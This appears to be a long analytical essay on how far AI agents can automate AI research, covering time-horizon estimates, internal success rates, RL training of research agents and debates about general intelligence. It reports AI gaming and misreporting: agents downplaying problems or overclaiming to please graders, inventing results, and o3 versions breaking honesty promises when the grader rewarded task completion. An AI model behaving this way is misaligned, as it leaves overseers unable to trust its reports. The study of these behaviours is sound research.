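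The same proportional increase in time horizon is harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. They found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The leading models of 2026 are well past the 2-to-30-minute range, so the similar difficulty of those tasks can't explain their recent gains.

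### METR's update of November 2026

By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, forecast in January that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, up from about 5 for Opus 4.5, and Cotra concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast was much too low. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR had warned that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks it includes.

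*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported results that included much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. It estimated that horizons double about every 3.6 months, which means tenfold growth in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original pace. Agents did somewhat worse on costlier tasks, and their judgment was weaker than experts' where feedback was slow or unclear.

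One of the judgment tasks was to design a new evaluation of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*. Another summary calls the designs "borderline-useful". Both descriptions could be accurate if the best designs came close to METR's standard without meeting it. The task resembles the shadow evaluations because the agent has to decide what would count as a good measurement before it can find out whether it is right.

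In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The task is further from machine learning, but it tests whether a model can recognise a weak argument that no experiment can expose. Sayash Kapoor, of the shadow evaluations team, told the magazine that the weak results on open-ended tasks were unsurprising.

METR's pilot of 30 November, which compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.6 as assistants, shows fast progress on work with a clear score. The time needed fell from eight hours to about 4.4, which METR counts as a 1.8-fold speed-up. METR assigned people to the two models at random, so the difference can't be explained by better researchers choosing the better model. But the running time of a fine-tuning script shows almost immediately whether a change has worked, so the result is weak evidence about research without such feedback.

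### Success rates inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to publish how often agents succeed at their researchers' actual work. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced that the company had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Some of these tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue.

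OpenAI's second report with the main title *Research acceleration* (2026), dated 18 November, describes where agents' performance remains uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the part of the system that runs trained models. The September announcement can still be correct, since an agent that sometimes finishes a job of several days may often fail at shorter ones. Agents can now get most published research code to run, but judging by the inference result, writing complex new code for a company's own systems is much harder.

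*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses these internal figures to argue that benchmark trends greatly exaggerate what agents can do. Extrapolating METR's scale to the best models of early September gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its internal work and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. When Naam compares estimates for the same models, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

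Gaps that large are unlikely to come from measurement error alone, but their exact size means little. The benchmark figures are extrapolated from a general index of AI capabilities, not measured directly by METR. Some real tasks may also be impossible as assigned, an objection that Naam addresses. If 15% of tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, so its measured horizon could be very short even if it were good at long tasks.

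The two OpenAI figures also suggest that task length is not the main difficulty in real work. In those figures, success falls from 80% at 12 minutes to 46% at about three hours, a roughly 15-fold increase in length. In the METR example, a sixfold increase is enough to cause about the same drop. Many short tasks must therefore be failing for other reasons, perhaps unclear instructions or missing background knowledge, which more reliable coding would do little to fix.

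### Remaining weaknesses in the newest models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, rates the model as still well below the company's human researchers and engineers. The model was less likely than earlier ones to ignore explicit constraints, make up inputs or falsely claim to have finished a task. These improvements match the table's verdicts on misreporting and suggest that instruction drift also declined. However, the model complied more often than recent Claude models when told to assert something it knew to be false, if it judged the harm to be low.

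The system card for the next version, Mythos 5.2, covers research judgment in more detail, though the evidence comes from a biology exercise in which people worked with the model. The card, as quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), reports "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". The model was very capable at reviewing literature and analysing data, but it cited work with only shallow relevance, overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing methods, and misjudged which technical details mattered. No report from the exercise has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

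According to the card, earlier models made the same kinds of error. Few other sources state directly that a failure of judgment has persisted from one model to the next. The errors also resemble those in machine learning research, where agents in MLS-Bench recombined known methods and presented the result as new. Models with these weaknesses can still be very useful to people who supply the judgment themselves. Mowshowitz reports METR's estimate that AI has made research and development inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast.

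Neither the shadow evaluations nor InnovationEval included Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) is the closest test of the first two. It gave them and four other models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra rank highest on its index of general capabilities. For Gemini 4, the nearest evidence is Google's internal figure in Naam's comparison, which covers the company's everyday work, where a person has usually already decided what the agent should do.

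## Whether training can remove the failures that remain

The newest models still make poor research decisions, so several groups have tried to train models for research directly. They use reinforcement learning, which makes an agent more likely to repeat whatever earned it high scores.

### How an agent would learn from its projects

In a common version called GRPO, the model makes several attempts at the same task. Each attempt then gets an advantage:

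advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes every step of an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If four attempts to find a better learning-rate schedule score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, training would reinforce the last, discourage the first and leave the other two roughly unchanged.

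This works well for short mathematics problems, but research projects are slow and expensive. On the shadow evaluations' budget, a single comparison of eight attempts at one question would take six days and up to $24,000 of model use. Many good decisions, such as choosing a question worth answering, also can't be scored reliably.

It is also hard to assign credit for one early choice. Suppose an agent picks an unsuitable dataset in step 3 of a 92-step project and does everything else well. Training on the low score makes all 92 steps less likely, including the careful debugging. This would average out over many projects, because good debugging also occurs in projects that succeed, but the cost of running projects limits how many the agent can attempt.

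### Rewarding ideas that work

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) made the problem easier by training a model only to propose ideas. Other software wrote the code for each idea, ran the experiment and returned a score. The two tasks were to train a small language model as well as possible in 25 minutes and to improve a method for teaching a 1.5-billion-parameter model mathematics.

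Even this was expensive. Each round on the language-model problem tested 128 ideas on 1,024 GPUs, so 68 rounds could take about 29,000 GPU-hours.

The training raised the average score of the model's ideas from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds on the mathematics problem, and from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds on the language-model problem. The best score in each round fluctuated without a clear upward trend, which matters because one excellent idea is worth more in research than many decent ones.

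Even the rise in the averages may have come mainly from the model learning to propose ideas that are easy to code, rather than better ideas. Ideas whose code failed scored zero, and both final averages were below the scores of the unmodified code (0.48 and about 0.31). If every mathematics idea that ran scored 0.45, the increase in the share that ran, from 56% to 76%, could account for the whole rise in the mathematics average.

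Its proposals also became less varied. Ideas for the language-model problem that either swapped one standard layer for another or averaged saved copies of the model rose from 51 of 128 at the start to 119 by the end. The model's written reasoning also became shorter. Si and colleagues think this happened because longer reasoning tended to produce complicated ideas, which more often failed to run.

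Training can raise the average score without improving the best result. Suppose a safe idea always scores 0.5, while a bold one scores 1 in a tenth of attempts and 0 in the rest. The safe idea has the higher average, so training moves the model towards proposing only safe ideas. The best result in a batch is then 0.5, whereas a batch with 20 bold ideas would have an 88% chance of containing a 1.

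*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this narrowing follows from maximising the average score, even if the learning process is otherwise ideal. If two ideas score equally well but the model proposes one of them ten times as often, that idea gets about ten times the reinforcement, and the gap between them grows. The paper's remedy is to scale rewards by the inverse of an outcome's probability, so that rare successes count for more. Using this in research would also require software that can detect when two differently worded ideas are the same.

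Si and colleagues tried showing the model its earlier ideas, rewarding longer reasoning and penalising similar ideas. They saw no clear gain in the early rounds and stopped. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains agents to research questions using text and images, waits until the agent's behaviour has narrowed and its reward has stopped rising. It then returns to a copy of the model saved before the narrowing and resumes training with a larger bonus for varied behaviour and a lower learning rate. This kept the agent improving past the point where it would otherwise have stalled, though nobody has shown that it would help agents invent training methods.

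Si and colleagues got better results with a search that didn't change any model's weights. They gave leading models the scores of earlier ideas and asked for improved or entirely new ones. The best mathematics result was 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% scored by the best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment. On the language-model problem, the best idea cut the time to reach a fixed level of accuracy from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the human record was 2.1 minutes. These models were stronger than the one Si and colleagues trained, so the results don't show that search is better than training in general.

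### Rewarding good plans

Training doesn't require running experiments if a judge can score the plan. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), from Meta, extracts research goals from published papers, along with a rubric for each goal that lists what a good plan should cover. The model writes a plan from the goal alone, and a frozen copy of the same model grades it against the rubric. This takes little compute and works in many fields, and the researchers checked the method in a 225-hour study with machine learning experts.

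A plan can satisfy a rubric and still fail. Si and colleagues cite their own earlier studies, in which ideas from language models often looked convincing but proved ineffective when human researchers carried them out. A rubric taken from a published paper may also penalise a good plan that takes a different approach from the paper's.

### Faraday

The start-up Inherent is trying to train research judgment into an AI agent. Its founders include former DeepMind researchers, and it has raised $50 million, according to The Next Web's *Ex-DeepMind researchers raised $50M to build AI*. In August 2026 the company announced Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter agent. Inherent's *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) claims that Faraday outperforms Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at replicating research, a task that the company says requires "research taste".

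Faraday directs GPT-5.5, which runs in Codex and writes code for it. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is therefore between that model with a trained supervisor and the same model without one.

The company's paper, also titled *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, describes the training. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) removed figures from 100 published papers to make 310 tasks. In each task, the agent reads the rest of the paper and has one hour, using a seventh of a GPU, to reproduce the missing figure. The full experiment often doesn't fit in that hour, so the agent has to decide how to shrink it while still testing what it was meant to test.

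Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a rubric for each task. A GPT-5.5 judge then scored how closely the figure matched, how well the results supported the paper's claim, whether the experiment tested what the paper described, how well the agent used its computing budget, and whether it acted honestly. The judge could read all the agent's files and rerun its code. Training used the average of three verdicts to reduce noise.

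The judge also helped assign credit by giving each turn of the project a weight. If it gives a crucial decision a weight of 3 and a routine command a weight of 0.5, each token of the decision influences training six times as much as a token of the command. Falck and colleagues report that this weighting helped keep training stable, but it relies on the judge to identify which decisions mattered.

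Faraday scored higher than both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine learning tasks it had trained on, and on 60% of 68 new tasks about AI for science. Its average score on the new tasks was 6% higher than Opus 4.8's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's. Before training, the same small model, with the same scaffold and coding tool, scored lowest of all the agents, so the training clearly helped. Falck and colleagues also ran 24 rounds of automatic improvements to GPT-5.5's prompt, which barely reduced Faraday's lead.

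Some of what Faraday learned is directly relevant to the failures in research projects. In one task, when training failed, its coding tool tried to build a network by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network. In another, Faraday repeated each experiment five times, while the best GPT-5.5 attempt used one seed. But Falck and colleagues chose these examples from the tasks where Faraday had its largest leads. Faraday only matched Opus 4.8 on the judge's scores for honesty and faithful implementation.

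Faraday trained on this judge's scores and its rivals did not, so part of its lead could come from a better fit to the judge's preferences. On tasks chosen because two versions of the judge disagreed, the judge's rankings had a correlation of 0.19 with those of human experts, compared with 0.30 between two experts. Ignoring ties, the judge and an expert put about 60% of pairs in the same order, and two experts about 65%. In a separate check of 41 cases where the judge had given Faraday a clear lead, experts preferred Faraday's work to both rivals' in 29, when chance would give about 14. This supports the judge's strongest verdicts but not the average result.

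Faraday was also trained on hour-long projects, over more than 450 updates, each based on 80 attempts. With six-day projects like those in the shadow evaluations, that many updates would take over seven years if done one after another. Falck and colleagues tested Faraday on eight tasks with more time and computing, and it beat Opus 4.8 on five, but eight tasks are too few to settle whether its skills carry over to longer work.

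### Learning to please the grader

Falck and colleagues suggest that judging a whole attempt after it ends may discourage reward hacking, because the agent has no fixed test to exploit. But the agent can still learn what the judge likes. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current AIs routinely downplay problems to score well.

A trait can spread even if nobody intends to reward it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, whose simplest form is

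change in a trait's average = covariance of trait and reward / average reward.

Suppose half of an agent's reports overclaim, and the judge scores them 0.6 on average and honest reports 0.5. If each round of training makes each kind of report more common in proportion to its score, the share that overclaim rises to 54.5% after one round and 86% after ten. Under this rule, training also can't reinforce behaviour that never occurs, so if no attempt abandons a failing strategy, the agent can't learn to do so from its scores.

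An agent could go further and work out what the grader will reward. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes this reward-seeking from reward hacking. A model that decides not to cheat on a test because a grader would probably notice is seeking reward without hacking it. Its behaviour is fine, but might change if it thought nobody was checking.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026) measured this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and a second copy on documents saying the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

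| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78, so the later version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader would reward. A similar trend of varying strength appeared across 14 coding tests of style preferences, such as which quotation marks to use. Højmark and colleagues warn that more training may not remove the problem. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that behaves well only to get a high score is graded the same as one that would behave well anyway.

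The effect may not be universal. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, but did not find the effect. Differences in the models or in the amount and variety of training could explain this.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, gives a mathematical framework for how training makes traits more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of training, more varied tasks favour strategies that work across all of them, such as seeking reward. Suppose training reinforces 10,000 successful attempts. With a single task, a trick that works only there could be reinforced all 10,000 times. With a hundred tasks, each such trick could be reinforced at most about 100 times, while working out what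 the grader checks could still be reinforced 10,000 times. *Physics of RL* reaches the same hypothesis with a toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking win out even if it is very rare at first.

Doing the research properly also works across tasks, so variety alone doesn't determine which habit an agent learns. Reward-seeking has an advantage where the judge gives higher scores for something other than good research, such as a confident claim. This is a risk for Inherent's approach, which relies on varied tasks to produce skills that carry over to new ones.

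### Which failures have a score

The table shows what could provide a training score for each failure.

| Failure | Possible score | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Code that does not run | Whether the program finishes | Few; this failure has largely faded |
| Numbers from the wrong run | Match between the report and the logs | Software can certify only about a quarter of numbers |
| Hidden reruns | Match between the report and a complete list of runs | The agent must not be able to edit the list |
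| Underpowered experiments | Whether the finding holds with new seeds | Repeating experiments multiplies the cost |
| Stopping early or dropping a good idea | Gain from continuing from the same point | Someone has to pay for the extra work |
| Keeping a failing strategy | Results of copies that switch, against copies that don't | Agents rarely switch on their own |
| Narrow search | Best result in a batch | Needs many attempts at a task with a reliable score |
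| Choosing a weak question or an unconvincing test | Opinions of experts or AI judges | Experts are slow and AI judges unreliable |

Reporting failures are the most promising targets for training, because an agent's report can be checked against its logs. Some of this training may need only a judge. OpenAI describes scenarios for reinforcing good traits, including one that tests whether a model acknowledges uncertainty or overstates a scientific conclusion. The checks should vary and include the files, because a model that learns which claims a judge examines could overclaim elsewhere.

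A program could also score early stopping, abandoned ideas and failing strategies, but only on tasks where it can measure the final result. An agent trained on those tasks might learn to try a second approach when the first stalls, but on an open question no score would show that the first had stalled.

There is no comparable score for choosing what to test. Replication partly avoids the problem because the published paper supplies both the question and the answer. Falck and colleagues went a step beyond replication with 20 invented variations on published experiments, and their judge preferred Faraday to GPT-5.5 on 19 of them. But they had not checked the judge against human experts on such tasks, so Faraday could have won by doing better research or by better matching what the judge rewards.

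## Do the failures show that general intelligence is missing?

Agents are bad at choosing what to test, and nobody has found a reliable way to score that choice. They may be bad at it because they have learned only what developers can score. If so, agents may lack general intelligence, and fixing their failures one at a time won't produce a good researcher. Whether that is right depends first on what "general intelligence" means.

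### Three meanings of the term

General intelligence can mean breadth. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Current models have plenty of breadth, since a single model can review a literature, repair a rented server and write a proof. But their abilities are uneven. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents are far better at checking training runs than at writing complex inference code.

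General intelligence can also mean learning from few trials, which François Chollet's 2019 definition emphasises. The evidence on this ability is mixed and changing quickly. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than people to work out unfamiliar puzzle games. During 2026, leading models began to improve with practice at a board game, though longer practice has added little so far.

The third meaning of general intelligence is good judgment where no score exists, such as knowing when to abandon an approach or which result to distrust. Agents clearly do badly at this. But if general intelligence just means this judgment, saying that agents lack it only restates the failures. A lack of general intelligence would explain them only if a single missing ability caused them and also caused failures outside research.

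### The argument in four premises

The case that general intelligence is missing needs four premises:

1. The same failures recur across models and scaffolds.
2. They share one cause, which also appears outside research.
3. Training on checkable tasks does not supply what is missing.
4. Automating AI research requires it.

If all four are true, AI systems won't take over AI research until developers find a different way of training them.

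Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, both on the core team of the shadow evaluations, support parts of this argument. They expect agents to speed up narrow, checkable work without bringing about broad self-improvement. But Narayanan does not seem to accept the whole argument. In a September 2026 note, he sets aside the agents' lack of creativity and judgment because developers might overcome it soon, and bases his own argument on other bottlenecks.

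### The same failures in different models

Fei and colleagues found the same patterns in all eight of their pairings of model and scaffold. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one shadow evaluation with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, they saw nearly every failure they had seen with Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw.

The evidence comes from only five runs, including two pilots without reasoning, and some of the shared labels are broad. For example, "poor awareness of resources" covers both Opus 4.8, which spent too little of its budget, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which spent its budget too soon.

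The same failures probably recur across AI models, but this shows little more than that no single company or scaffold is to blame. Even if every model failed in the same ways, similar training could explain it. AI companies train their models on much the same text and then reward them for much the same kinds of finished, checkable work. Models trained this way should make similar mistakes whether or not they lack a general ability.

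### One cause or several

The best support for a single cause is that similar weaknesses appear in very different work. METR's researchers found that model-designed evaluations were of little or no use. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Mythos 5.2 misjudged which details mattered in biology, and agents learning a board game tried few types of deck. In each case, the agent had to judge how good something was before getting any outside feedback.

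But the shadow evaluations also contain evidence against the idea that agents lack a single faculty of judgment. In its last review of the TabPFN paper, the agent's own reviewer wrote that "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage". The human expert, Viet Nguyen, made almost exactly the same objection. The model could therefore recognise the flaw when reviewing the paper, but it submitted the paper anyway. It failed either to rank that objection above the minor ones or to act on it.

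The experts' scores don't suggest one simple deficit either. David Africa gave the personas paper 3 out of 4 for originality but 2 for quality and 1 for clarity, which would be odd if the system's main problem were a lack of originality. The study's coauthors could not agree on what to call the problem, which Kirgis and colleagues attribute to a lack of consensus on what the terms mean.

If one cause produced all the failures, they should also tend to rise and fall together from model to model. In the runs Fei and colleagues collected, Opus 4.8 had somewhat fewer failures overall than Qwen3.7-max but invented results far less often. One could answer that inventing data is a fault of honesty, not intelligence. That seems fair, but then the single cause no longer explains one of the most serious failures.

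Poor research judgment can't show by itself that general intelligence is absent. A new doctoral student has general intelligence by any definition but may still run underpowered experiments and cling to a first idea, and experienced researchers do this too.

### What the proofs in mathematics show

In 2026 AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, a field in which a computer can check the answer. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found by Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A month earlier, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a basic problem in logic, takes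 exponential time to solve.

These results rule out the crude version of the third premise, that training with checkable answers teaches only shallow tricks. Lean can check whether a step is valid, but not whether it helps prove the theorem. A system working on a hard theorem gets no credit for a partial proof, so it has to choose promising intermediate results, drop approaches that fail and keep a long argument consistent. Agents have trouble with these same skills in machine learning research.

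Mathematics is still unusually well suited to automated research. Bernhard Riemann posed the question in 1859, and everyone agreed on what would count as an answer. Failed attempts also waste little besides computing time. If each attempt at a proof has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, a system that makes 5,000 independent attempts has a 99% chance of finding at least one proof, and Lean can check which attempts are valid. If an agent wrote 5,000 machine learning papers with the same success rate, about five would be good, but a person would have to identify them.

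Human guidance explains only some of the success. Alpöge describes steering the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). An internal Claude model found the core of the 3-SAT algorithm with no human input, though it too worked on a question that people had already made precise.

The proofs are evidence of deep problem-solving, but they don't test whether a model can choose a question or recognise a convincing experiment. Comparing them with the rejected papers is also a little unfair, because the shadow evaluations used older models. Mythos 5.2 is a better comparison. Its failures of judgment in biology date from the same month as the Riemann proof, which suggests that strength in mathematics has not yet fully carried over to judgment in research. The direct test would be to give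 an open research question to the model that found the proofs.

### How much of AI research needs this judgment

Kirgis and colleagues argue that an agent can't arrive at a good set of hypotheses, or at a decision to start over, by raising a score step by step. OpenAI's figures suggest people still do most of this work. By mid-August 2026, agents in its research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour, yet OpenAI reports that high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of their output. Over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

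Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, gives the best case against the premise. Ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, and agents are good at that. In one test of speeding up a small training program, Opus 4 made it run three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

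Anthropic argues that even if Claude never develops good taste, each researcher can direct far more work than before. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March, staff on its research teams estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much, an estimate Anthropic says is probably somewhat high.

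Narayanan replies that doing tasks faster does not necessarily speed up progress. Many software companies now have AI write nearly all of their code, but they still need programmers and release software only moderately faster. Narayanan expects AI to take over the work that people can specify as tasks, while people keep doing the work between those tasks that nobody can specify.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

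METR staff spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they tentatively attribute 80% of the acceleration to AI and are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

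The estimate is very uncertain and rests partly on an index that Anthropic compiles from benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that this index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the released models alone could fit a single jump followed by growth at the old rate. Only the unreleased models make a lasting acceleration clear.

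Readers can't check the most important step because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers. METR adds that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. The assessment also came at a sensitive time, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR takes no payment for such work, but it accepts free use of the models.

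Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. Cotra is at METR but did not work on the assessment. Progress comes from better methods and from more training compute. If between half and two-thirds of the earlier progress came from methods, and only that part has sped up, methods must now be improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times because the estimates are uncertain. Finding better methods in turn takes labour and computing for experiments. In a simple model where the two count equally,

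rate of improvement in methods ∝ √(labour × experiment compute),

so with the same computing, labour must rise by the square of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9 times. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, which brings Cotra to a rough figure of 10. Anthropic's staff informally report 12, but such reports are weak support when the company itself thought an earlier one too high.

If the figure is roughly right, research can speed up enormously while agents still have poor judgment. But the work left to people limits the speedup. If people kept a tenth of the work and did it at their old speed, research would go only 10 times as fast even if agents did the rest instantly. A larger speedup would require handing over some of the judging as well. This is Amdahl's law, which Kapoor and Narayanan give as one reason to doubt forecasts of explosive progress.

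The gains may also run out. *Does AI speed up research?* describes a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR, in which an agent is like a robot that picks every apple up to a certain height. It finds apples that people had missed but can't reach higher ones, so returns fall sharply. METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too, according to Mowshowitz.

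The premise therefore probably holds for full automation but not for large speed-ups. This difference matters for safety because, under Anthropic's policy, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress when the pace doubles and AI is plausibly the cause, even if agents do not work alone. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met this condition. Separately, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had crossed its early warning threshold by mid-July, though METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

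### The case for separate gaps

The rival argument has three premises:

1. Each failure has its own cause.
2. Several failures have already faded as developers improved models and scaffolds.
3. The rest will follow.

Much of the evidence on scaffolds supports the first premise, because different faults have needed different fixes. Outside scoring stops agents from choosing a lucky result, separate notes preserve details that a running summary loses, and an outer loop keeps an agent working. The second premise is true of crashes and repeated actions, and there are signs of wider progress. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

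Anthropic comes close to endorsing the whole argument. It suggests that research taste may be another thing that AI does badly for a time and then masters, as it did with explaining jokes. Some forecasts also depend on the argument, such as Benjamin Todd's extrapolation, quoted by Mowshowitz, that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027. This could hardly happen if the failures of judgment persisted. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes several people who shortened their forecasts after METR's assessment, including the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, but also many who remain sceptical.

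The weakest premise is that the remaining failures will fade too. The failures that faded most clearly produced an error message, and the remaining ones mostly don't. Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks in its coding sessions rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May. But the example Anthropic gives is finding out why thousands of training jobs were crashing. The engineer left the method open, but everyone could see when the crashes stopped, so the figures don't show that failures without an error message are fading.

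The comparison with jokes is useful because no program could score explanations of jokes either, so the lack of an automatic score is evidently not an absolute barrier. But a person can judge such an explanation in seconds, while a verdict on a research direction can take months. Anthropic admits that great research judgment might not come from more compute and data, and might need a new idea such as a successor to the Transformer. It considers this unlikely because every capability it can measure has kept improving. Judgment is hard to measure, so this trend is only modestly reassuring.

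### Research judgment as a separate skill

Research judgment may instead be a separate skill that a generally intelligent system can lack but can learn. This fits how people learn research. Students don't become more intelligent over a doctorate, but most get better at telling a promising experiment from a waste of time, largely by running many experiments and having supervisors criticise them.

Faraday is some evidence that models can learn in a similar way, since training on replication made a small model better at research without making it larger. In a different kind of test, Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had gone off course and asked Claude models what they would have done next. A Claude judge that could see how the session turned out preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the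 time.

Anthropic points out that these figures don't show that the models have better judgment than researchers, because it picked moments where the human choice left room for improvement. Almost any different suggestion might have looked good. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, but it is only about two standard errors if the two results are independent. It also concerns single steps, and an agent could choose each next step sensibly without ever evaluating whether the project is worth continuing.

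The middle view is also open to doubt, because nobody has shown a model learning judgment for projects that last weeks. Faraday trained on one-hour projects. If longer projects always need a human supervisor to say what was good, teaching the skill may be too expensive even if models could learn it in principle.

### Where the views predict different things

| Observation | A general ability is missing | The gaps are separate | Judgment is a separate skill |
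|---|---|---|---|
| New shadow evaluations with stronger models | Engineering improves, but experts keep rejecting the papers | Failures disappear one by one | Papers improve mainly after training on research decisions |
| An agent trained on machine learning research tries biology | It does no better, and struggles with new kinds of question in its own field too | Only the failures that training targeted become rarer | It improves somewhat, and quickly with practice in biology |
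| Failure rates across many models | All rise and fall together | Each moves on its own | Failures of judgment move together, apart from crashes and dishonesty |
| Anthropic's pace while people still set direction | It levels off as human decisions become the bottleneck | It keeps rising as agents take over those decisions | It depends on whether training in judgment works |

Kirgis and colleagues plan to run the first of these tests, using shadow evaluations of more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5, Fable 5 and better scaffolds. Comparing failure rates would take less work, because Fei and colleagues have already labelled 800 runs. Their eight models are too few for a firm answer, and a weak model may do badly at everything for ordinary reasons. But if agents that judge experiments poorly were no worse than others at deciding when to start over, the idea of a single missing ability would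 be hard to defend.
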